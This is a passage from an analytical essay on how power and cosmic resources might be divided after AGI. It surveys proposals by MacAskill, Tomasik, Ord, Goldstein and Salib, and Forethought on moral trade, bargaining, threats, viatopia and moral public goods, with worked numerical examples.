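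The paper's remedies include testing whether people understand a deal, letting deals be cancelled if they were plainly foolish when made, and limiting how much anyone can stake. With a 10% limit, the minority in the example above would have 0.19% of resources if its view were vindicated and 0.09% otherwise. The limit would make the possible gain much smaller, but a mistake would no longer be ruinous.

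*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) is the author's summary of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected. OscarD worried that two rival powers expanding into space would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources by racing to grab them. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give both countries' values some weight in its decisions. This would remove the rivalry, but supporters of a moral view that neither government wanted to include would have no independent power to turn to.

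Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate this well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. The paper's calculation leaves out this option because it assumes one of them will win without a deal.

Owen Cotton-Barratt liked the idea of clauses that would let later people escape a bad deal, and suggested that today's negotiators could go further by agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people in the future to work out fair terms. This leaves room for insights that nobody has had yet, which can't be written into a contract. But it protects a minority less than a definite share would, because what the minority gets depends on how the people in power later interpret "fair".

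### Putting off permanent choices

MacAskill would like governments to avoid permanent commitments that they lack the wisdom to make. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating a permanent version after five years, and it took effect four years later.

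However, temporary terms can defeat the purpose of an early deal. Suppose the United States and China share power for 20 years, and by the end one of them has a 99% chance of winning a race. The other would then have to accept almost any terms. Both would expect this, so they might spend the 20 years racing for a better position.

They could avoid some of this by making only a small guarantee permanent. In the example with even odds, suppose the winner must always leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units. An even chance of 9,000 or 1,000 units is worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 3,000, compared with 100 if there is no deal. Permanently guaranteeing each country 10% would therefore give both most of the benefit of an equal split, while leaving 80% of resources open to later decisions.

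MacAskill also suggests limiting early claims in space through bans, a requirement for international approval, or informal norms. These limits could take effect only when they become relevant, for example once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new space law could also prohibit claims to resources outside the solar system without an international agreement. This rule might meet little opposition today, because hardly any policymakers expect it to matter soon.

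Limits of this kind have to be in place before the first launches. If a government changed its mind 20 years after launching a probe at 99% of the speed of light, a recall order would take almost 2,000 years to catch up with it. The limits would also have to bind every country that could launch. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes early work in this area as promising, but less clearly useful than work on the problems the organisation ranks highest.

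Goldstein and Salib object to a related idea, the "long reflection" that MacAskill recommends in *What We Owe the Future* and thinks could be worth spending many centuries on. At 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. They argue that a society could spend two centuries preparing for changes that large only by preventing them, which might mean banning space settlement and AI development.

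This is a strong objection to stopping growth but a weak objection to waiting before claiming other stars. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. An economy growing at 3% a year would take about 700 years to become a billion times larger, and even one that doubled every year would take 30. Until then, a ban on claims outside the solar system would not cause a shortage of energy.

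Thirty years may still be too short for a minority to win people over. The Quakers took 88 years to get from the Germantown petition to a rule against owning slaves, and they only had to persuade other Quakers. AI might speed up such arguments, but a delay helps only if people use the time to debate their values.

### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) offers a general goal for the period before permanent choices are made. MacAskill defines a viatopia as a stage society passes through on its way to a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is like. He compares society to lost travellers who don't know their destination but can see that they should head for higher ground. A viatopia might be rich, peaceful, and good at trade and coordination. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, and help better arguments win.

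MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims for a chosen ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias look terrible to most people now. When many huge problems arrive together, solving them one at a time gives little guidance on choices such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but he no longer assumes that reflection must take long if AI helps with it.

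A viatopia would suit rare insights well, because it wouldn't require anyone to know in advance which insights are correct. But when MacAskill posted *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) for discussion, readers doubted that its goals were as uncontroversial as they sound. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. David Mathers asked why we should be better at describing a viatopia than a utopia, and noted that the essay's list of goals didn't include preventing the concentration of power.

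Mathers's second point is easier to fix than Wei Dai's, and MacAskill's other essays make preventing autocracy a priority. Wei Dai's point is harder because a majority that designs a process for finding the best arguments will probably design one that favours its own way of arguing, and the holders of a strange but correct view may lose under rules that everyone else considers fair.

Goldstein and Salib raise a different problem, which is that aiming for a viatopia could favor a bad gamble. MacAskill's precise definition requires a viatopia to have an expected value of at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group could seize power and would then have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible, while keeping democracy and markets would certainly produce one worth 45%. Only the coup could lead to a viatopia, but its expected value is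 10%, far below 45%. MacAskill's definition describes a target and doesn't imply that anyone should gamble everything on reaching it. Still, the example is a useful warning for people with a rare insight, who may be tempted to take such gambles because they are sure the ordinary future will miss something important.

### The case for keeping markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib propose keeping liberal societies' existing institutions and adapting them to AI and space settlement. They argue that markets will still collect information that no central planner has, because much of it exists only in the choices people make when they see prices. Democratic leaders need the support of a large part of the population, so it is cheaper for them to provide things that benefit everyone than to bribe each supporter. Voters can improve matters without knowing the best policy, by noticing that things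 are going badly and removing the people in charge.

Goldstein and Salib also think these institutions make value lock-in less likely. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed and which elections, rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats lock-in as a purely technical question. But the argument is less reassuring if the country that wins an intelligence explosion isn't a democracy or stops being one along the way, and they mostly discuss AGI arising in liberal societies.

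Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in would matter much if markets and democracy survived, since markets can make selfish people better off without any moral progress. But markets serve the preferences of people who can pay. In the eighteenth century they served planters and buyers of cheap sugar, while enslaved people were bought and sold. A society that failed to see that digital minds matter could likewise have efficient markets in them. Goldstein and Salib accept that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of something other than satisfied preferences. They also argue that AI systems with their own goals should have legal rights, but a majority would have to agree first.

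In a forum reply to someone who made a similar case for markets, Toby Ord noted that a market outcome can be efficient even if one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable. A large transfer of wealth could lead to a better outcome, but then most of the improvement would come from the transfer, not the market. Goldstein and Salib do rely on taxes and transfers, so their proposal helps a minority without property only as far as the government is able to redistribute wealth.

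Their support for early property rights in space conflicts with part of their case for democracy, which is that voters can reverse bad decisions. A government can't redistribute star systems if it can't defeat their owners. Goldstein and Salib could avoid most of this conflict by limiting early property rights to the solar system, where a later government would have a better chance of enforcing a change.

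## A small minority trading with a large majority

Whatever rule first divides the stars, their owners can trade shares afterwards. A minority that starts with very little might gain a lot this way without changing anyone's mind, as long as the majority wants different things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach one.

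### Moral trade on a small scale

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He eats meat because it is a little more convenient, and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

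People can trade even if they want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still work if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the original plan as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own cause, so they should still agree if they both think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

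Moral trade has happened in elections. In 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested US states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was not in doubt. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained a vote where it might matter and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. A 2012 website was meant to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

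Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating meat. He could back this up with a deposit that he loses if he cheats. She also has to believe that he would have kept eating meat without the deal, which is much harder to check because even Paul may not know. A greengrocer's customers don't have this problem, because they don't expect to get vegetables for free.

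### Bargains between unequal rivals

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies similar reasoning to groups competing to control the future. Brian Tomasik's priority is reducing suffering, and he expects that people who share it could often get more by compromising than by fighting.

In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Whoever builds AGI first will decide. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each can expect 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of termites. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, which might guarantee each side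 about 60.

Many bargains would leave both sides better off than fighting. One standard way to choose among them is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the bargain that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from a fight. Tomasik illustrates it with a formula in which a compromise worth A to the welfarists is worth 100 − A²/100 to the ecologists. He works out the case where the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning, and the same formula gives the other rows.

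| Welfarists' chance of winning | Expected value of fighting (welfarists, ecologists) | Value of the bargain (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33, 89 |
| 1% | 1, 99 | 6, 99.6 |

The weakest minority gains the most proportionally. It gets six times what it could expect from a fight, but this is still only 6% of what it wants. Tomasik accepts that the shares in such bargains depend on power and have little to do with fairness.

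He also advises small movements that expect to grow not to settle too early for too little. But waiting can go wrong, and he compares it to Groupon's refusal of a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, two years before Groupon's market value fell below that figure.

### The Milky Way for one side, the other galaxies for the other

Moorhouse and MacAskill start with a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can get most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

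Suppose most people would be almost entirely satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and so would like to fill every other reachable galaxy with happy lives. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest, both get a future they consider close to the best possible.

The numbers can be very favourable to the minority. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the majority owns 99. If r units are worth r/(r + 1) to the majority, its preferences are quickly satisfied, and no amount of resources could ever be worth more than 1 to it. It sells 49 units to the minority:

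| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's holding | 99 units | 50 units |
| Value to a quickly satisfied majority | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Value to a linear majority | 99 | 50 |
| Minority's holding | 1 unit | 50 units |

The minority ends up with 50 times as much as before, while the quickly satisfied majority loses about one percentage point of the maximum value it could ever have. In the same trade, a majority with linear preferences would lose 49.5% of what it has.

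The parties could make such deals before anyone reaches another galaxy. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's notes to the essay, they mostly trade contracts and claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. Advanced AI could make these contracts easier to negotiate and very hard to break.

But the parties might be unable to check whether a trade is honoured. Tomasik points out that a signal from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, would take about 55 million years to reach its centre. A majority that gave up distant galaxies on the condition that nobody suffered there could wait millions of years to learn that the buyers had broken their promise. Tomasik suggests that the parties could agree on a compromise before the first launch and build it into every spacecraft, or settle each galaxy with a mixture of groups that watch each other. The first method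 works only if AI systems can keep the same goals for billions of years while they learn and change.

Trade also can't help a view that nobody holds. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that at least one person in a million would come to hold the correct moral view and want to use most of their resources to act on it. Ord thinks moral trade is unlikely to make the world worse by the standards of a correct view that everyone has missed, because he expects most people's views to be roughly right. His argument is less reassuring if the missing insight concerns beings who own nothing and can't complain, such as some digital minds, because two owners could agree to a deal that harms those beings.

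### What could a poor minority offer?

A majority whose preferences are quickly satisfied loses little by giving up 49 of its 99 units. It still prefers 99 units to 50, though, so it will want something worth at least one percentage point in return. If all units are alike, the minority can't offer that much, because handing over its only unit would leave the majority with 51, which is still worse than 99.

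The minority has something to trade if its unit is somewhere the majority especially wants to be, such as our solar system. If the majority values that unit as much as 50 distant ones, it gains by trading 49 distant units for it. This works even with a majority that values resources linearly, because the two sides value the location differently. They might also differ in how much they like planets with liquid water, or in how soon they want their benefits. A patient minority could trade goods it owns today for claims on resources in the far future, which would be much quicker than outsaving everyone else for centuries.

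Different attitudes to risk can also make a small holding valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that aliens already occupy all the distant galaxies. The majority's 99 units are all out there, and the minority's unit is safely at home. The majority's expected value is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. If it swaps 49 of its distant units for the safe one, its expected value rises to

0.9 × 51/52 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.933,

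while the number of units the minority can expect to have rises from 1 to about 44. A linear majority would refuse, because its expected holding would fall from about 89 units to 46.

This example overstates the minority's bargaining power because it assumes the majority owns nothing safe. If ten of the majority's 99 units were also safe, the same swap would make the majority worse off. A majority is likely to own most of the nearby resources, so a poor minority can't count on having anything the majority lacks.

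Cooperation may be the most valuable thing a small minority has to offer. Suppose the two sides will otherwise fight for all 100 units, and the minority has a 1% chance of winning. To a quickly satisfied majority that values x units at x/(x + 1), fighting is worth 0.99 × 100/101, or about 0.9802, and keeping 50 units for certain is worth 50/51, or about 0.9804. So the majority would do slightly better to give away half the units than to accept a 1% risk of losing them all. A majority that valued every unit equally would insist on keeping at least 99.

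The majority would give up at most half, and the minority might have to settle for much less. The minority would get nothing for its cooperation if it had no chance of winning, which might be the case if the government had loyal AI systems for its army and police. In a democracy, the minority could still offer its votes. Ord notes that a small party that holds the balance of power often supports several of the government's bills in return for the one policy it cares about most.

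### Goods that serve two views

The minority could also offer to use its resources in a way the majority likes, or pay the majority to use its resources in a way the minority likes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if some way of using the same resources would almost fully satisfy both. For example, hedonists might want bliss while others mainly want wisdom, and the two groups could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. If they instead split the resources equally and used them separately, each group would get half of what it could have had with all of them. The shared society is better for both if each considers it more than half as good as its own ideal.

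Trade can work even if each side thinks the other's favourite use of resources is almost worthless, provided some compromise gives each side nearly everything it wants. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could probably agree to create people who have both, but a group that wants a planet left as untouched wilderness can't share it with one that wants to turn it into a computer.

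A poor minority may do best by trading for small changes to what the majority already plans to do. Suppose the majority runs its 99 units with digital workers, whose welfare matters only to the minority. If treating them well uses up 1% of what those units produce, the minority's single unit can compensate the majority for doing so everywhere. If it uses up 10%, the same unit covers about ten of the majority's units. Moorhouse and MacAskill give digital welfare as an example of something a minority could improve considerably with few resources. This trade does not require the majority's preferences to be quickly satisfied.

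A minority can gain bargaining power if what it wants to produce is also useful to the majority. Tomasik imagines two AI systems, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If the paperclip side is twice as powerful, one would expect the staple side to get a third of the resources. But if someone finds a design for staples with room for a paperclip inside, the staple side can offer to put paperclips in its staples in exchange for more than a third, and the paperclip side has nothing similar to offer.

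### Why similar views may gain least

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority may find it harder to trade with people who nearly agree with it than with people who want different things, and call this the "narcissism of small differences". For example, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Each would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment, than by trading with the other.

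Trade could work badly for a minority whose rare insight corrects a detail of the majority's view. Suppose both sides want to fill the universe with happiness, but the minority has discovered that a different kind of experience is far better. Both want the same stars for the same general purpose, so neither has much reason to sell. The minority might do better with persuasion, since the majority already accepts most of its premises. A minority with completely alien values will find it hard to persuade the majority but may find it easy to trade.

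### The limit when both sides have linear preferences

Trade can achieve much less if neither side's preferences are ever satisfied. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers two parties that each own a galaxy and value resources linearly. Without trade, each has one galaxy that is ideal by its own standards. At best, they could find a use of both galaxies that is ideal for both parties, which would double what each had. To gain a hundredfold, 100 equal parties would need a single good that was nearly ideal for all 100 value systems, and Forethought doubts that such a good usually exists.

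The limit is different if the parties are unequal. A minority with one of 100 units of resources could gain up to a hundredfold, because a perfect shared good would make all 100 units ideal for it. But the majority could gain only about 1%, from the use of the minority's unit. It would therefore agree to use the shared good everywhere only if it considered that good at least 99% as valuable as its favourite.

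Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many linear views could meet such a standard, because each is likely to favour a very specific use of resources. If no use of resources serves both sides, and both value all resources in the same way, they have nothing to gain from a deal. Tomasik's paperclip and staple systems are then indifferent between a guaranteed split and a fight in which each side's chance of winning everything equals its share of the split, at least if the fight uses up no resources.

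Some parties would even prefer to fight. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half of all matter would then be worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it, so this person would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such people are rare.

### Other buyers

The minority in the galaxy case is the only buyer. In reality, it would have to bid against everyone else with linear preferences, including people whose preferences are selfish.

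Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess about how common these competitors will be. They think the share of altruists among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind will be about ten times their share of the whole population when the bargaining happens. For example, if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will be about 1% of the linear group. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this means that about a tenth of the population does.

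Suppose all these people are equally rich and together buy everything that the quickly satisfied majority is willing to sell. The altruists then get about 1% of it, which is ten times their share of the population but far less than the half that the minority gets in the example with one buyer. Altruists may also disagree among themselves, so the share that goes to any one moral view, including the correct one, could be much smaller.

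People who care about what happens on a cosmic scale are unusual today, and they tend to be altruistic. But linear preferences of every kind may become much more common as people get richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill balanced these effects without data on how they compare, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower than their guess.

People who are not yet rich might give up most of their claim to distant galaxies in return for health, comfort and security. Once they have these, they may want the galaxies for themselves, which is a reason to bargain early. A small movement that expects to grow therefore faces a dilemma, because if it follows Tomasik's advice to wait for more supporters, it could find that nobody wants to sell any more.

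### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill see threats as a serious challenge to their hopes for trade. In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice could credibly commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, which she would use for something he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas a trade would have left both better off.

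Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could produce with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats than about threats to cause harm, which usually give more leverage for the same resources.

People with moral concerns that others don't share are especially vulnerable to extortion. Alice gives up little by making her threat because she doesn't care what happens to the animals, and Bob takes it seriously because their welfare matters so much to him. Those who hold the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats of their own. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

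It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer to trade. Ord notes that somebody who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat hoping that vegetarians will pay him to stop. Ord is not very worried about this, because if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. But refusing to make offers doesn't protect vegetarians if the other side makes the first move. Trust is also a problem again, since Alice can always claim she was going to mistreat the animals anyway.

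How much harm threats do depends largely on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value, because 1% of resources produces bad instead of an equal amount of good. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the harm from that 1% outweighs the good from the other 99%, and the future is worse than nothing. People who weigh bads this heavily might prefer a world without bargaining to one in which a few threats fail and someone carries them out.

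A group that learns to cooperate may also become a better target for threats. Forethought points out that if people can act together to produce what they all want, someone can threaten them all at once with something they all dislike. It still expects cooperation to leave the group better off overall by its own standards, but people who focus on preventing bad outcomes would bear much of the risk and get less of the benefit.

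### Possible remedies for threats

Most legal systems already restrict threats. Threatening violence is often a crime, and courts can refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed under duress (unwillingly or without a reasonable alternative). Laws against blackmail cover some other threats. But the law can't forbid every demand that comes with an unpleasant alternative. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. No existing system rules out every threat that could destroy value, which suggests that it may be very hard to define objectively which demands count as threats.

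Groups with different values would also have to agree on what counts as a threat, and a group that expects to gain from threats has a reason to object. A law against threats would have to be enforced everywhere someone could carry one out, including galaxies that inspectors might take millions of years to reach.

MacAskill and Moorhouse refer to a 2018 proposal by Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering. Baumann suggests that a potential victim of threats adopt a "surrogate goal", which means coming to care about something harmless that it didn't care about before, in the hope that threats will target that instead. For example, an AI system might come to dislike a certain meaningless object as much as it dislikes suffering. Carrying out a threat to make the object would then hurt no one. This works only if others believe the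 new aversion is real. The system could still lose resources to extortion, since it would have as much reason to give in as before.

A minority could also commit itself never to give in, which would make threatening it unprofitable. But the technology that makes this commitment believable would also make the other side's threats believable, so both sides might rush to commit first. If both commit, the side that made the threat carries it out. Researchers have published little about any of these remedies. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not studied threats in depth, and that some people avoid publishing on the subject because learning about threats can make them more likely.

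### How trade turns out on different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these arguments to judge whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, meaning one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. Their answer depends on which moral view is correct, and in particular on whether value has an upper limit, whether bad things weigh heavily, and whether good and bad things cancel out before the limit applies. For the middle column of the table, they assume that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

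| The correct moral view | Some people carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; goods and bads cancel first; bads don't weigh very heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit; goods and bads cancel first; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit; goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| No upper limit; bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views are compatible with it | Unlikely unless other views are compatible with it |
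| No upper limit; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other views are compatible with it |

They conclude that preventing threats is very valuable, even if it takes substantial resources, because most of these views are sensitive to threats. They also conclude that people should make sure the views that need very little get a small share of resources.

The last column is probably too optimistic about views that count goods and bads separately. On such views, a small amount of suffering can spoil the future, and people could cause it through cruelty, carelessness or a mistake about which beings can suffer, as well as through threats. For linear views, the table doesn't show most of what a minority could gain. If trade raised a minority's share of resources from 0.1% to 1%, the minority would achieve ten times as much by its own standards, but the future would still be far from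 mostly great.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the essay, MacAskill's personal guess is that the future will on average be worth 5–10% of the best possible one if humanity survives. He had previously put the figure below 1%, and he became more hopeful in large part because some people might reach the right view and trade with the rest. He calls it a "big caveat" that his optimism sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which threats could cause.

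### When the majority bans what the minority values

The galaxy case assumes that the majority doesn't care what the minority does with its purchase. Real majorities often care what other people do, even in places they will never visit, and under majority rule they could forbid it.

A future majority might ban the most valuable kinds of experience or mind because they seemed disgusting or strange. MacAskill compares this to drug laws. Most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelics, and a hedonist could argue that this outlaws some of the best experiences money can buy, although legislators were mostly thinking about health and public order. Moorhouse and MacAskill warned that the correct moral view might look alien to most people, so the most damaging bans could also be the most likely.

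A ban can take almost everything from the minority while giving the majority very little. In principle, the minority could then pay the majority to lift it. But voters may support a ban mainly to show which side they are on, and each of them has little reason to think about how it harms other people. Tomasik also cites research in which offering people money made them less willing to compromise on a sacred value, while offering a concession on another sacred value made them more willing. The utilitarians might therefore get further by promising to protect Earth's wilderness forever than by offering to pay for permission.

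A constitution could prevent such bans by letting each group do as it likes with its own galaxies. But it would then also protect a group that wanted to torture digital minds, or threaten to. An exception for serious harm would help, but people would have to agree on what counts as harm and which beings can suffer it. Some people think it is wrong to create a mind that can feel nothing but bliss. If enough of them sat on the court that interpreted the exception, they could use it to close down the utilitarians' galaxies.

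## Many owners paying for a shared moral good

When two equally rich owners have linear preferences, trade can at best double what each achieves. A million such owners could gain far more if each wants something different most but all care a little about the same thing. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that even quite selfish owners might then agree to spend nearly everything on the thing they all care about. A rare value system could gain or lose from such an agreement, depending on how many people give it some weight.

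### How caring slightly can be enough

A moral public good is something, such as an end to extreme poverty, that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Moral public goods* (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble cares enough about the peasants to want every noble to give, but not enough to give alone. If every noble gives one coin, the peasants gain a thousand coins in total, at a cost of one coin to each noble.

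The economist Milton Friedman had noticed the problem in 1962, when he wrote that people might all help to relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". Forethought points out that Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who had overlooked it.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something all the owners value, such as civilisations of happy people. To each owner, a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 and a galaxy of her own simulations is worth 1,000, so an owner who decides alone will choose the simulations. But if all the owners agree to fill their galaxies with the shared good, each gives up 1,000 and gets 1,000,000, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own values.

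Nobody in this example has become less selfish. The galaxy owners would each do nothing alone, yet together they would pay for everything.

### Where the three results come from

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work out a more detailed case, in which 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. The value of an outcome to each person is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what she spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what she spends on simulations of herself, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

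She puts each dollar where it adds the most value. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as she buys more, while a dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025. If she acts alone, a dollar spent on the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on simulations.

If one person owns everything, he buys basics until another dollar spent on them adds only 0.025 to his utility. This happens when √x = 20, so he spends $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on simulations.

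If 10 billion people each have $10,000 and act alone, each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. In total, they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on simulations.

If they can coordinate, each person contributes a dollar on the condition that everybody else does too. Each person's dollar then adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of simulations, so everyone stops buying simulations. They also stop buying basics sooner, when another dollar of basics adds only 0.05. At that point √x = 10, so each person spends $100 on basics, for a total of $1 trillion, and the remaining $99 trillion pays for the shared good.

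| | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

By this formula, coordination raises the value each of the 10 billion people gets from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the galaxy example because 10 billion is only twice the number of people needed to make the agreement worthwhile. With four billion people, a coordinated dollar would add 0.02, so everyone would keep buying simulations.

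How widely power has to be spread depends on how selfish people are. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor guess that people might well value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and perhaps even a few billion times.

### How many holders a rare value needs

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a rare value. If its holders are equally rich and have linear preferences, they gain by pooling their resources when the number of holders, multiplied by the weight each gives the value relative to her private good, is greater than 1. The following numbers are only an illustration:

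| People who share the value | Weight relative to a private good | Number × weight | Worth pooling for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | No |
| 100 | 1/50 | 2 | Yes |
| 8,000 | 1/1,000 | 8 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

The mechanism favours values that many people hold weakly over values that few people hold. Even the hundred people who give their rare value a weight of 1/50 might not fund it if they also belong to the million who give some common good a weight of 1/1,000 and can join only one pool. A dollar they commit to the common pool is worth 1,000 times as much to them as a dollar spent on themselves, while a dollar committed to the rare pool is worth only twice as much. They would choose the rare pool only if they valued its cause more than ten times as much as their private goods, and anyone who valued it that much would already be paying for it alone.

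A smaller group can draw its members away from a global pool if it is still large and they care much more about the group's good than about humanity's. Forethought gives the example of a billion nationalists in a world of 10 billion people. They give their nation's benefit a weight of 1/100 and the good that all humanity shares a weight of 1/10,000. Cooperating with each other multiplies the value of their money by 10 million, while cooperating with everybody multiplies it by only one million, so they leave the global pool.

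Someone who champions a rare insight might therefore do better to persuade a million people to care about it slightly than to persuade a hundred to devote themselves to it. The British abolition movement worked partly this way, because it needed only a little from each of the many people who signed its petitions.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also conclude that which shared goods people care about may matter more than how much they care. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave much of space as an empty nature reserve. They might also fund vast numbers of happy humans when other kinds of minds could get more joy from the same resources. If the majority has missed an insight about digital minds, an agreement to pool resources could spread that mistake across every galaxy.

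The model is more encouraging if moral realism is true, because people from many traditions might then give the correct moral view at least a little weight. If values diverge completely, people have no shared good to pool resources for.

### When spreading power lowers shared spending

The examples so far assume that people never tire of the private good. If they do, a single owner may spend more on the shared good than many owners would. The table takes formulas like those Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor tested and applies them to a world with 20,000 units of resources, owned either by one person or equally by 100. As before, x is a person's private spending and g is everyone's spending on the shared good.

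| What each person values | Shared spending by one owner | By 100 acting alone | By 100 acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.05g | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| √x + 0.05g | 19,900 | 10,000 | 19,999 |
| x up to 100 units and nothing beyond that, + 0.005g | 19,900 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A tenth of spending always goes to the shared good | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With the square-root preferences, an owner who acts alone stops spending on herself after 100 units. If a hundred owners each do this, their spending on themselves uses up half of all the resources. Coordination more than makes up for this, because each unit an owner puts toward the shared good then brings 99 more from the others.

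In the third row, coordination doesn't help because it raises the value of a contributed unit to only 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, while a private unit is worth 1 until a person has 100 of them. The owners therefore satisfy themselves first, and a single ruler leaves almost twice as much for the shared good as they do. This assumes that the ruler cares about the shared good at all.

The fixed-share preferences in the last row resemble how people behave today. People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. If this continues, coordination would change nothing, because making the shared good cheaper would not lead anyone to spend more on it. But a value's rarity would not reduce each person's support for it, since a hundred people who always gave it a tenth of their income would do so however few others joined them.

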